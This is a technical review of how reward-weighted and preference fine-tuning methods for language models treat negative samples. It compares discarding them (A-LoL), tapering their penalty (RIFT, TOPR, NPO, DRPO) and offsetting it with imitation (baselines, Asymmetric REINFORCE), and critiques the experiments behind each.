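DPO, which uses rejected replies, earned the highest reward, but its replies were longer and less varied, and its results depended more on the random seed. Human raters compared some of the models' replies with the preferred replies in the test set. On safety, A-LoL sequence won 63% of 49 comparisons and lost 14%, while DPO won 54% of 43 and lost 30%. On helpfulness, A-LoL sequence won 54% of 127 and lost 31%, while DPO won 48% of 138 and lost 43%. The safety samples are too small for the difference in win rates to mean much. GPT-4, judging about 250 helpfulness comparisons per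 model, found a larger gap, with A-LoL sequence winning 55% and DPO 41%.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of discarding, since the methods differ in several ways at once. An ablation by Baheti and colleagues comes closer. They replaced priority sampling with random sampling from the full dataset and ran this version twice, once with the negative advantages left in and once with them set to zero. They report that removing the negative samples improved performance, but they show this only as validation curves for a single task. The importance weight in A-LoL never falls below 0.1, so a negative sample keeps at least a tenth of its penalty however improbable it becomes. The ablation therefore supports discarding negative samples over giving them a penalty that never fades to zero, but it provides little evidence about penalties that do.

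### Reddit replies and the relative cut-off

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a 355-million-parameter chatbot on either 88,000 upvoted or 87,000 downvoted Reddit replies. The reward was the sum of five scores between 0 and 1, for fluency, safety, engagement, likely upvotes and variety of vocabulary. About 36% of the upvoted replies and 48% of the downvoted ones had a negative advantage, so A-LoL never trained on them.

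Training on upvoted replies with A-LoL sequence raised the total reward from 2.93 to 3.28. Training on downvoted replies raised it from 2.87 to 3.18, which is higher than the 2.95 that ordinary fine-tuning reached with upvoted replies. Baheti and colleagues take this as evidence that the filter can extract a useful signal from poor data.

The two reference models were only 0.06 apart before A-LoL began, which makes the result less impressive. The downvoted data were hardly worse as measured by the five scores. The experiment does not show what happens when most of the data score badly on the reward itself.

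A-LoL's cut-off is relative to the reference model, because its value head estimates the reward that model would get. In the second run the reference model had learned from downvoted replies, so the cut-off was lower and 52% of the replies passed. If every reply in a dataset were insulting, A-LoL could still keep the less insulting ones and make them more probable. An absolute cut-off, such as correctness, avoids this problem but leaves nothing to learn from on a prompt where every answer fails.

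A relative cut-off can remove much less than half of the data. In an experiment on dialogue based on given facts, A-LoL removed 39% of a dataset known for replies that strayed from those facts, but only 10% of a corrected version.

### The costs of discarding

Le Roux et al. and Liu et al. both report better results from keeping negative samples under a bounded penalty. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trains models to judge code, a positive-only method performed worse than one that kept negative samples.

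Discarding samples can waste computation. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO on synthetic counting problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base. On a set of mixed difficulty, the model generated 19,200 answers, and fine-tuning used only 7,961 of them. When the data already exist, discarding can instead save time. A-LoL's training, including the value estimates, finished sooner than ordinary fine-tuning on all the preferred replies. This is a weaker defense of discarding when each answer requires a computationally heavy run of code or a long search.

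Discarding wrong answers mostly removes data from hard prompts. In Chaudhry's mixed set, the 34 hard prompts out of 100 supplied only 595 of the 7,961 retained answers, and five prompts had no correct answer. GRPO finished 8 to 11 percentage points ahead on the test problems. On the hard test problems, the base model solved 29%, the fine-tuned models 23% to 30% and the GRPO models 41% to 58%.

Part of this gap may come from how the two methods weight correct answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning counts each one equally, so a prompt that the model solves seven times in eight gets seven times the weight of one that it solves once in eight. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it gives each correct answer a weight of √((1 – p)/p), where *p* is the success rate. Ignoring differences in length, the correct answers to both prompts then have the same total weight. A positive-only method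 could use the same weights without penalizing any answers.

Developers can also obtain more positives for hard prompts. STaR, an early relative of RAFT, gives the model the correct answer to a difficult problem and asks it for reasoning that leads to that answer. Chaudhry drew new samples from the improving model in three rounds, which recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. GRPO drew new samples at each of its 300 steps, so the rest of the gap does not measure only the value of negative samples. The study also covers only one kind of problem and one base model.

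Discarding bad samples still has a drawback. Le Roux and colleagues argue that without negative samples, the model has an incentive to stay close to the behavior policy, which produced the data, and that this limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples. This fits with the lower bound on expected reward, which, as *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes, becomes looser as the model moves away from that policy.

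For example, suppose that μ produces two responses equally often, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3. Always giving the first would maximize expected reward, but the reward-weighted optimum gives it a probability of only 75%. Sampling from the new model and refitting raises this to 90%, and a third round raises it to 96%. A-LoL's cut-off speeds this up because the average reward is 0.6, so the second response has a negative advantage and is dropped in the first round. If the rewards are 1 and 0, a perfect fit already puts all the probability on correct answers, and the pull affects only how the model divides that probability among them.

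## The case for bounding the penalty on bad samples

Some researchers keep the bad samples but reduce the penalty on each response as it becomes less probable. Training then acts mainly on mistakes that the model still makes, and the loss again has a lower bound. Most of the experiments support this approach, but some of the published gains may have other causes.

### The penalty as a factor on the gradient

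For a response with a negative weight *w*, the plain signed objective moves the parameters along w · ∇log π. Each bounded method multiplies this gradient by a factor *f* that depends on the response's probability. The chain rule gives *f* for any loss. For example, a penalty on the probability itself, instead of its logarithm, has f = π because ∇π = π · ∇log π.

| Method | Loss for a weight of –1 | Factor *f* | Floor |
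|---|---|---|---|
| Plain signed objective | log π | 1 | None |
| Linear penalty (RIFT) | π | π | 0 |
| Unlikelihood training | –log(1 – π) | π/(1 – π) | 0 |
| TOPR | π/μ, or 1 + log(π/μ) if π exceeds μ | min(π/μ, 1) | 0 |
| NPO | (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where r = π/π_ref | 2r^β/(1 + r^β) | 0 |
| DRPO | Implied by its update | min(1, (e^τ · π)^k) | 0 |

Liu and colleagues' method, RIFT (reward-informed fine-tuning), keeps the log-probability for good responses but penalizes the probability itself for bad ones. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to stop language models from repeating themselves, raises the log-probability of not producing the bad text.

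The other three methods each compare the response's current probability with a reference value. TOPR (tapered off-policy REINFORCE), from Le Roux and colleagues, uses the response's probability under the behavior policy μ. NPO (negative preference optimization), from Zhang and colleagues, uses the response's probability under π_ref, the model before unlearning began. Zhang and colleagues derived the NPO loss from DPO by dropping the preferred response, and the parameter β controls how gradually the penalty fades. DRPO (dynamic remoteness-aware policy optimization), from Huo and colleagues, applies the full penalty until the response's surprisal, –log π, passes a threshold τ, then shrinks the penalty exponentially at a rate *k*.

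An exponential in the surprisal is a power of the probability, so DRPO and TOPR are closely related. Huo and colleagues point out that TOPR is the case of DRPO where *k* is 1 and the threshold is the response's surprisal under μ. NPO's factor approaches 2r^β when *r* is small, so its β plays the same role as *k*.

The next table gives the factors for a response whose probability has not changed since the start (a ratio of 1), has fallen tenfold, or has fallen a hundredfold. It treats the behavior policy and the reference model as the same model.

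| Factor | Ratio 1 | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

With a β of 0.1, NPO still applies three quarters of the plain penalty after a bad response's probability has fallen a hundredfold. As β goes to 0, the factor multiplying the penalty goes to 1 everywhere and NPO becomes gradient ascent. NPO and TOPR also differ when a bad response has become more probable than it was at the start. At ten times the starting probability, TOPR's factor stays at 1, while NPO's rises to 1.82 for a β of 1.

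The linear penalty and unlikelihood training have almost the same gradient for improbable tokens but very different gradients for probable ones. The gradient with respect to the logit of a token with probability π has size 1 – π under the plain penalty, π(1 – π) under the linear penalty and π under unlikelihood training. For a wrong token with a probability of 0.99, these sizes are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99, so only unlikelihood training pushes the token's logit down strongly.

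### Which losses have a floor

Raising a bad response's surprisal by a small amount lowers the loss by that amount times |w| · *f*. The loss can therefore still fall by a total of |w| times the area under *f*, plotted against surprisal from its current value to infinity. Under the plain penalty, *f* is always 1 and the area is infinite. Under TOPR, once π is below μ, *f* shrinks by a factor of *e* with each unit of surprisal, and the remaining area is π/μ.

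By this test, *f* must fall to zero fast enough to keep the area under it finite. If *f* fell in proportion to 1/surprisal, the area would grow like a logarithm and the loss would still have no floor. A small constant weight such as RIFT's –0.2 would not create a floor either. It would only make the plain loss fall a fifth as fast.

Le Roux and colleagues prove a related result for a family of methods that multiply the gradient by the ratio π/μ, clipped to a chosen range. By their Proposition 3.2, the objective, which training maximizes, has an upper bound if the lower clipping limit for negative samples is zero. With any limit above zero, the objective is unbounded if the data contain a negative reward, because even a limit of 0.001 permanently leaves a thousandth of the plain penalty in place.

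Liu and colleagues also prove that their loss is bounded below, and the result holds despite a small error in one formula. They state that a negative sample with reward *r* contributes between *r* and 0. The contribution is –r · π, which is positive when *r* is negative, so the correct range is 0 to |r|. For a reward of –0.2, the range is 0 to 0.2.

TOPR's objective also captures a bad response's contribution to the model's expected reward exactly, as long as π is below μ. That contribution is the reward times π, which equals μ times the reward times π/μ, the term TOPR uses. In the earlier example of a response with a reward of –1 and a thousandth of its original probability, the plain logarithm put the contribution at +5.9, while TOPR gives the correct value of –0.001. For positive samples, TOPR uses the logarithm, which underestimates their contribution. The whole objective therefore stays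 a lower bound on the expected reward unless some bad response has become more probable than it was under μ.

In the three-response example, A and B had weights of +2 and +1, and a plain penalty of –2 on C drove B's probability to zero. With TOPR's tapering factor, the penalty shrinks toward zero as C's probability falls, so A and B settle at 2/3 and 1/3 whatever the weight of C. Discarding C altogether leads to the same probabilities, so in this idealized case the penalty only makes C disappear sooner. A lasting advantage over discarding has to come from elsewhere, for instance from prompts for which the data contain no good response, or from parameters that prompts share.

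### RIFT's penalty on long responses

RIFT's definition multiplies the reward by π(y|x), the probability of the entire response. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. A weight of –0.2 then gives its gradient a factor of magnitude 8 × 10⁻²¹, while a correct response of the same length has a factor of 1. If the software computes the loss as defined, the penalty is far too small to affect training, and RIFT is effectively rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

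Unlikelihood training has the same problem when applied to whole responses. TOPR avoids it because π and μ give a response the same tiny probability when training begins, so the ratio π/μ starts at 1.

The *RIFT* preprint mentions neither a length correction nor token-by-token computation, either of which would produce a working penalty. If the loss summed the probabilities of individual tokens, a token with a probability of 0.8 would have a factor of 0.8. This loss would still have a floor, but it would differ from the one the paper defines, and it would substantially penalize ordinary words in wrong answers.

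The proof accompanying the definition has the same problem. Liu and colleagues want to show that minimizing their loss raises a lower bound on expected reward, which requires dividing each bad response's probability by μ. They replace 1/μ with 1/C, where C is the smallest probability the behavior policy gives any response in the data. With the 200-token response in the data, 1/C is at least 2.4 × 10¹⁹, so the bound is correct but useless in practice. Keeping 1/μ would have led to TOPR's ratio.

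In one experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the reward for wrong answers on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with three runs per setting. Rewards of –0.2, –0.5 and –0.8 led to average accuracies of 37.5%, 36.8% and 37.2%, with standard deviations between 1.1 and 1.6 points. They interpret this as robustness, but accuracy would also stay flat across this fourfold range if the penalty had no effect.

### RIFT against rejection-sampling fine-tuning

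For their main comparison, Liu and colleagues used 3,000 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, and 4,000 from NuminaMath. Each model generated eight answers per problem. RIFT used all the answers for training, with a reward of +1.0 for correct ones and –0.2 for incorrect ones, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning used only the correct ones. The table shows Mean@8, the accuracy averaged over eight sampled answers and then over seven mathematics benchmarks.

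| Training problems | Model | Before training | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Further gain with RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.5 | 25.6 | +11.4 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.0 | 45.8 | +2.9 |
| MATH | Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 42.4 | +1.9 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43.0 | 37.9 | +6.1 |
| NuminaMath | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.5 | 35.9 | +1.8 |
| NuminaMath | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.0 | 45.4 | +3.4 |
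| NuminaMath | Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 39.0 | +3.9 |

RIFT outperforms rejection-sampling fine-tuning in every comparison. (The preprint lists one gain as 1.4, but its own averages give 1.8.) But the two methods also used different training software and different learning rates, 1 × 10⁻⁵ for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for RIFT.

The higher learning rate may have hurt the baseline. Fine-tuning the DeepSeek model on its own correct answers lowered its accuracy from 43.0% to 37.9%, a surprisingly large drop for training on text the model had written itself. The largest gain, +11.4, also depends on an unusually weak baseline. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached only 25.6% after training on 15,941 correct answers to MATH problems, but 35.9% after training on 11,235 correct answers to NuminaMath problems. The choice of problems may explain part of this difference, since Liu and colleagues consider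 NuminaMath closer to the benchmarks. The preprint does not report a run of rejection-sampling fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, which would have largely settled whether the higher rate weakened the baseline.

Within each collection, RIFT's advantage over rejection-sampling fine-tuning grew with the share of problems that had both right and wrong answers. For the three Qwen models trained on MATH, shares of 84.7%, 64.9% and 32.4% corresponded to gains of 11.4, 2.9 and 1.9 points. For those trained on NuminaMath, shares of 51.5%, 57.6% and 86.6% corresponded to gains of 1.8, 3.4 and 3.9 points. This pattern suggests that the negative samples help by providing a contrast with the right answers, but the evidence is weak because it comes from six data points and an uneven comparison.

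The Pass@8 gains range from 1.4 to 3.8 points, excluding a reported gain of 19.1. That gain appears to result from a copying error, because the preprint's baseline Pass@8 results are identical to another model's Mean@8 results. Liu and colleagues published the paper in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue, in July 2026.

RIFT needs less memory than methods that compare the model with a second one. Its memory use peaked at 20 to 22 gigabytes, while DPO, which keeps a reference model loaded, used more than 41. *NFT* (Chen, 2026) also supports the use of negative samples, reporting significant improvements over rejection-sampling fine-tuning with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters.

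### TOPR on grade-school and competition mathematics

Le Roux and colleagues provide a better test, because they compared several ways of using the same stale data. They had Meta's Llama 3 8B generate 16 answers to each of the 7,473 training questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They then trained the model on these answers in a single pass, without new samples, a baseline or a KL penalty. As training went on, the model moved further from the version that had generated the data.

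The plain signed objective raised accuracy at first and then collapsed. By the end, most outputs lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the grading program needed to find the result. This happened even though only about a third of the training answers were wrong, and gradient clipping at a threshold of 1 did not prevent it. PPO made little progress because its clipping soon stopped the update on most samples. DPO did better but ended well below TOPR, the only one of the four methods that substantially reduced invalid outputs.

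Training on only the correct answers was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy than TOPR on all the data. The difference came mainly from questions the model had solved rarely or never. On MATH, for which the model wrote 32 answers per problem, TOPR almost doubled the base model's accuracy.

Some of this gain may reflect better formatting rather than better mathematics, since an answer could be marked wrong only because it lacked the required phrase. A second experiment suggests that training improved both formatting and mathematics. Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to judge whether solutions to MATH problems were correct. Its accuracy as a judge rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, while the share of verdicts that the software could not read fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. If unreadable verdicts counted as wrong, accuracy on the readable ones rose from about 50% to about 72%. This experiment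 had no positive-only run for comparison, so it does not show how much the negative samples contributed.

### How much negative weight a taper allows

Le Roux and colleagues used the baseline to look for the best mixture of good and bad samples. They built two sets of 50,000 answers to GSM8K questions, one with 10% correct answers and one with 50%, and varied the baseline so that the effective proportion of positive examples ranged from 1% to 100%.

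In both sets, accuracy was highest at an effective proportion of around 10% to 20% and dropped markedly above 50%. The optimum on MATH was similar. At 10%, the penalties have nine times the total weight of the rewards before the taper reduces them. Reaching a given proportion by selecting samples gave slightly better results than reaching it with the baseline.

Many penalties on bad answers also push down good ones, because answers share words and parameters. TOPR counters this by tapering the weights of negative samples only. A good answer whose probability has fallen keeps its full weight, so training can raise that probability again. Le Roux and colleagues compared TOPR with truncated importance sampling, a symmetric method that multiplies both kinds of samples by min(π/μ, 1). When the effective proportion of positive examples was low, TOPR recovered from the loss of good answers but the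 symmetric method did not. When the proportion was high, the two performed almost identically, and the symmetric method reached a slightly higher peak accuracy. TOPR's asymmetry therefore seems to make training more robust, but not to improve results under ideal conditions.

Le Roux and colleagues also offer an explanation for why negative samples speed up learning. Training on a positive sample lowers the probability of every other response, including good ones that are not in the batch, and training on a negative sample restores some of that probability. If a batch contains one response with a weight of +1 and one with a weight of –1, both at full strength, their effects on the logits of all other responses cancel, so training changes only the logits of the two sampled responses. This calculation assumes a separate logit for each response, so in a neural network the cancellation is only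 partial.

The researchers then repeated the cycle of sampling and training several times, and TOPR learned faster than positive-only training. They got the best results on GSM8K when they generated 64 answers per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the batch with randomly chosen wrong ones. Accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they sampled uniformly from all answers. Once a model solves most problems, additional correct answers are largely repetitive. On MATH, the same selection was less effective in the early rounds, when correct answers were still scarce.

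### The cap on the ratio

TOPR's factor shrinks as π falls below μ and is capped at 1 when π rises above μ. Ordinary importance sampling uses the plain ratio π/μ for all samples, so its factor also shrinks as π falls below μ but can exceed 1.

With the default settings, Le Roux and colleagues found that ordinary importance sampling performed as well as TOPR. But the average length of the gradient under ordinary importance sampling kept growing during training, and they suspected that gradient clipping was hiding a problem. They repeated the comparison after raising the share of wrong answers from a third to 60% and the clipping threshold from 1 to 100. Ordinary importance sampling then damaged the model. By the end, 31% of its solutions were what the paper calls "bad reasonings", compared with 12% for the base model. TOPR also did worse after the change but still improved on the base model.

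This result is evidence for the cap but provides little evidence about the fade, because both methods have it. It also comes from deliberately unfavorable conditions, with two settings changed at once. For a developer with mostly correct data and standard clipping, the cap may make no visible difference.

### DRPO's controlled tests

A fixed taper such as TOPR's leaves open how fast the penalty should fade and where the fading should start. Huo and colleagues examined both questions in artificial environments where they knew the best action. They placed that action slightly beyond the point that positive-only training would reach, so that pushing away from nearby bad actions led toward it. They then added distant bad actions that contributed nothing useful.

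Increasing the total negative weight relative to the positive weight first raised the reward above the level of positive-only training. With more negative weight, the reward declined because the policy overshot the best action, and at the highest settings the policy collapsed.

In the same series of tests in which removing distant negative samples prevented collapse, Huo and colleagues found that shrinking all penalties by the same factor also prevented it. When they moved the penalty weight from the distant samples to the near ones, performance recovered only partly. The total size of the penalty therefore matters, as well as where it falls. But a uniform reduction works only if it is large enough for the particular mix of good and bad samples, and it also weakens the useful penalties. With a taper that goes to zero, the positive samples eventually dominate for any fixed mix.

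The researchers compared several tapers, matching either their penalties on nearby samples or their total penalties. The exponential taper kept most of the push from nearby samples and removed that from distant ones faster than tapers that fade as a power of the distance. But the environment's designers had made nearby penalties useful and distant ones harmful, so the result confirms that the taper works as intended, without showing that real data have this structure.

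The language model test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained on a fixed set of correct and incorrect solutions to the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. DRPO measured remoteness by the average surprisal per token. A first comparison used each method's best setting on two random seeds. Pass@8 was 15.7% for DRPO, 14.5% and 13.6% for the two tapers that fade more slowly, 14.2% for a uniform reduction, and 14.0% for positive-only training.

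A second comparison included other published methods. The TOPR entry is a variant that fits its own reference model, and AsymRE is the method of Arnal and colleagues.

| Method | Pass@8 | Accuracy of the most likely answer | Valid expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRPO | 15.72% | 7.62% | 99.40% |
| TOPR variant | 14.41% | 7.53% | 99.14% |
| AsymRE | 14.38% | 6.80% | 99.48% |
| DPO | 8.48% | 2.32% | 66.24% |

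DRPO beat the next best method by 1.3 points, which is a small lead for a test on a single task with a very small model. On the nine robotics datasets, its total score of 698.8 was practically equal to an established method's 698.5, and some of DRPO's entries were still provisional.

The DPO result is perhaps more informative, because DPO's loss also has a floor, yet a third of the model's answers were no longer valid arithmetic expressions. The loss depends only on the gap between the good and the bad response, so it can fall while both become less probable. A bounded loss can't fall indefinitely, but training can damage the model long before the loss nears its floor.

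### NPO in unlearning

The cleanest comparison between a plain and a tapered penalty comes from machine unlearning. In the fictitious-author tests described earlier, Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent and NPO with the same retain loss added to each, so the runs differ mainly in the factor on the gradient.

Gradient ascent collapsed, but under NPO forget quality rose and then held steady for several epochs. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only the NPO variants passed the 0.05 threshold for meaningful forgetting. At 10%, only NPO with the retain loss passed the threshold and largely preserved the model's other abilities. The answers about forgotten authors were fluent but wrong, like those of a model that had never read about them.

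Larger forgetting tasks required a larger weight on the retain loss. With the standard weight, NPO could forget 20% and 30% of the authors but not 50%, where forget quality was about 0.001. Raising the weight to 5 for half of the authors and 12 for 90% of them brought forget quality above 0.05 while model utility stayed above 0.55. In the 10% task, a moderate retain loss had also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserved the sentence patterns while NPO removed the facts. The hardest cases therefore needed both the taper and imitation of good data.

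These 2024 experiments tested unlearning, which has a different aim from reward-weighted training. Unlearning succeeds when the model resembles one that never saw the data, which favors a method that stops lowering the data's probability at some point. A developer who wants a wrong answer to become as rare as possible may care less about where the decrease stops.

### Whether the divergence ends

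One could object that all these methods only delay the problem. Each loss reaches its floor only at a probability of exactly zero, which no finite logits can produce. Zhang and colleagues say the same about NPO, because the logarithmic drift in their theorem on logistic regression is slow but has no limit. The proof assumes inputs that barely overlap. The plateau in the experiments does not contradict the theorem, since the learning rate shrank steadily after the first epoch.

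Huo and colleagues calculate how fast a single token's probability falls when training penalizes it repeatedly. With a taper, the exponential decline eventually slows, and the probability then falls in proportion to t^(–1/k), where *t* is training time. When *k* is 1, as in TOPR, each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the one before. With a weight of –1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.1 under both models, the first tenfold reduction takes roughly 45 to 90 steps, the second 450 to 900 and the third 4,500 to 9,000. Without a taper, each tenfold reduction takes only 12 to 23 steps.

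Supervised fine-tuning behaves in much the same way. If a prompt has one correct response, the loss reaches zero only when that response has a probability of exactly 1, which would require infinite logits. Training approaches that point ever more slowly, and this isn't generally considered a defect. A tapered penalty with a *k* of 1 is no worse in this respect than supervised fine-tuning. A small *k* gives much weaker protection. At a *k* of 0.1, each tenfold reduction in a bad sample's probability takes only about 1.26 times as long as the one before.

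### Whether a taper stops too soon

The slower decline is a drawback because some responses are worth suppressing even when they are already improbable. This drawback is more serious for DRPO and the linear penalty, which depend on a response's current probability and so can weaken the penalty on a rare mistake that training has never touched. TOPR and NPO instead use how far the probability has fallen since the start of training, so a mistake with an initial probability of one in ten thousand gets the full penalty at first.

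A weakness of ratios is that they multiply over tokens, so the same loss of probability per token reduces the penalty more in a longer response. In a 200-token response, TOPR's penalty drops to a tenth once the average token has lost a little over 1% of its probability. With a β of 0.1, NPO's penalty doesn't drop that far until the loss is about 14% per token. TOPR's reduction is correct for the response as a whole, since the exact text has become ten times less likely, but the model may well make the same mistake in slightly different words. DRPO avoids this dependence on length by using the average surprisal per token.

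Negative samples written by another model also have little effect in TOPR. If the model in training gives each token a probability 10% lower than the model that wrote the sample did, the probability ratio for a 200-token sample is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the penalty is negligible from the first step. Le Roux and colleagues used only data generated by the model at the start of each round, and they expect numerical difficulties with other sources. NPO compares the model with its own earlier state, so its ratio starts at 1 regardless of which model wrote the text.

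Huo and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. The probability of a bad response is not enough to tell whether penalizing it further would be useful. An old mistake may be obsolete because the model now approaches the problem differently, or it may be rare but still close to what the model would write after a small change in the prompt, and a taper does not distinguish between the two cases.

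Sampling new answers solves part of this problem. Le Roux and colleagues ran repeated rounds of training, each starting with new answers from the current model, which reset every ratio to 1. Mistakes that the model still made often enough to appear in the new answers got the full penalty again, but those that no longer appeared got none, however serious they would be.

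## The case for outweighing the penalty with imitation

A third group of researchers leaves the logarithmic penalty at full strength and adds enough imitation to outweigh it. Developers can raise the weight on good responses, lower the baseline to increase the weight of every response in the data, or add a term that pulls the model toward an earlier version of itself. All of these can keep the model's probabilities stable, but with most of them the loss still has no lower bound.

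### The baseline as a pull toward the data

Le Roux and colleagues explain the effect of a lower baseline by splitting the signed objective into parts. They start from the loss

L = –E[(r – c) · log(π/μ)],

where *r* is the reward, *c* is the baseline and the average runs over responses from the behavior policy μ. Using log(π/μ) instead of log π changes the loss only by a constant, because μ stays fixed during training.

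The good responses contribute the sum of –μ · r · log(π/μ). Let R⁺ be the sum of μ · r over these responses, and let μ⁺ be the distribution that gives each of them a probability of μ · r/R⁺. Apart from a constant, the contribution is then –R⁺ times the average of log π under μ⁺, which equals R⁺ · KL(μ⁺‖π) plus another constant. The same steps for the bad responses, with |r| in place of *r*, lead to –R⁻ · KL(μ⁻‖π). The baseline contributes *c* times the average of log(π/μ) under μ, which is exactly –c · KL(μ‖π). Adding these up gives their Proposition 3.1:

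L = constant + R⁺ · KL(μ⁺‖π) – R⁻ · KL(μ⁻‖π) – c · KL(μ‖π).

Minimizing this loss pulls the model toward the rewarded data and pushes it away from the penalized data. A negative baseline adds a pull toward all the data, including the penalized data.

Each unit of surprisal on a bad response lowers the loss by μ · |r| through the push and raises it by μ · |c| through the pull. The pull therefore guarantees a lower bound on the loss only if the baseline is no higher than the lowest reward. With such a baseline, no response has a negative weight, and Le Roux and colleagues object that this loses the information in the negative samples.

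The three-response example shows the trade-off. Suppose A, B and C are equally common in the data and their earlier weights of +2, +1 and –0.5 are rewards. For each baseline, the table gives the response probabilities to which training converges and the average reward at those probabilities.

| Baseline | Weights of A, B, C | A | B | C | Average reward | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +1.5, +0.5, –1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | No |
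| 0 | +2, +1, –0.5 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | 1.70 | No |
| –0.25 | +2.25, +1.25, –0.25 | 0.654 | 0.346 | 0 | 1.65 | No |
| –0.5 | +2.5, +1.5, 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 1.63 | Yes |
| –0.6 | +2.6, +1.6, +0.1 | 0.605 | 0.372 | 0.023 | 1.57 | Yes |

With a baseline of –0.5, the loss has a lower bound again, but C's weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from it. At –0.6, the model learns to produce C 2.3% of the time. A baseline of –0.25 keeps half the penalty, but the loss still has no lower bound.

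Lowering the baseline is also a worse way to remove a bad sample than discarding it. Discarding C leaves A and B with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and an average reward of 1.67, compared with 1.63 at a baseline of –0.5. The lower baseline adds the same amount to the weights of A and B, so it narrows the relative gap between a very good response and a fairly good one.

### The threshold in Asymmetric REINFORCE

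Arnal and colleagues' method, Asymmetric REINFORCE, is the signed objective with an adjustable baseline and no probability ratios. They argue that off-policy training should emphasize successes because a model has less to learn from another model's failures, which it might never produce, than from its own.

Their Theorem 4.2 describes where training ends up when each response has its own logit. Let r̄ be the average reward of the behavior policy. On average, training changes the logit of a response *y* at a rate proportional to

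μ(y)(r(y) – c) – (r̄ – c) · π(y).

The second term acts as a brake when *c* is below r̄, because it holds back responses that are already probable. Training then approaches

π(y) = max(0, μ(y)(r(y) – c) – τ) / (r̄ – c),

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result does not depend on the starting point, and several responses can survive.

When *c* equals r̄, the second term is zero, so each logit changes at a constant rate and the response with the fastest-rising logit eventually takes all the probability. When *c* is above r̄, the second term favors responses that are already probable, so the outcome depends on where training started. On-policy training has no such threshold because the baseline doesn't affect its average update.

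The response the model settles on at the threshold need not be the best one. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses worth 0, 0.8 and 1, which the behavior policy produces 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. With the average reward of 0.58 as the baseline, their logits change at rates of –0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. The model therefore settles on the response worth 0.8, because it was more common in the data than the response worth 1.

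A baseline slightly below the average does not solve this. The best response survives in this example only if the baseline is below 0.4, by the formula above. Theorem 4.3 of Arnal and colleagues covers the general case, where training repeats and each round's trained model becomes the next round's behavior policy. With any baseline below the initial average reward, the expected reward never falls from one round to the next. But training reaches the best possible reward only if the baseline is also below a second threshold, which depends on the data.

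A very low baseline slows progress. In the same example, once no weights are negative, each round with baseline c multiplies the ratio of the best response's probability to the second-best's by (1 – c)/(0.8 – c). This factor is 1.4 for a baseline of 0.3 but only 1.11 for a baseline of –1.

Keeping the baseline below the average reward does not give the loss a lower bound. In the table above, the average reward is 0.83, so the probabilities converge with a baseline of 0, but the loss still decreases without bound because C's logit keeps dropping.

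### Experiments with the lower baseline

Arnal and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 100 possible actions, random rewards between 0 and 1, and a behavior policy with an average reward of about 0.54. As the baseline crossed this average, the number of surviving actions fell abruptly from many to one. In a single round, raising the baseline toward the average from below increased the reward to as much as about 0.89, compared with 0.999 for the best action. Over 40 rounds, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to lower rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less, because they had eliminated good actions too early.

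The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, with eight answers per problem and rewards of +1 and –1. They replaced the behavior policy with the current model every 250 steps. The baseline was the average reward for the problem plus an adjustable shift, so the critical shift was zero for every problem.

When the shift was negative, training accuracy tended to rise as the shift approached zero, and test accuracy showed the same trend more weakly. At zero and above, both collapsed, sooner for larger shifts. In a further test with the Llama model, all seven runs with a shift of zero collapsed, while a shift of –0.1 made training more stable. The model also learned faster and reached higher final accuracy with the lower baseline than with GRPO, although Arnal and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need more testing.

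These results are good evidence that a small change in the baseline can prevent a collapse, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. The theory predicts that the model will settle on one answer per prompt, and that answer could be correct. To explain the fall in accuracy, Arnal and colleagues argue that a language model needs diversity to handle many different problems. The models' outputs did become less varied, but this would also happen in other kinds of breakdown.

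Clipping can also prevent this collapse, without lowering the baseline. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school problems with outdated answers, using the group's mean as the baseline. Plain REINFORCE collapsed, but REINFORCE with clipping performed almost identically to GRPO, whether or not it used probability ratios.

An independent comparison had mixed results. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports average accuracies of 48.4% for Asymmetric REINFORCE and 46.4% for GRPO over seven mathematics benchmarks. Asymmetric REINFORCE was ahead on MATH500 (79.2% to 70.2%) and GSM8K (85.8% to 80.4%). GRPO was ahead on three sets of competition problems, including AIME 2025 (18.5% to 14.2%), but those sets contain only a few dozen problems each, so the differences may be due to chance.

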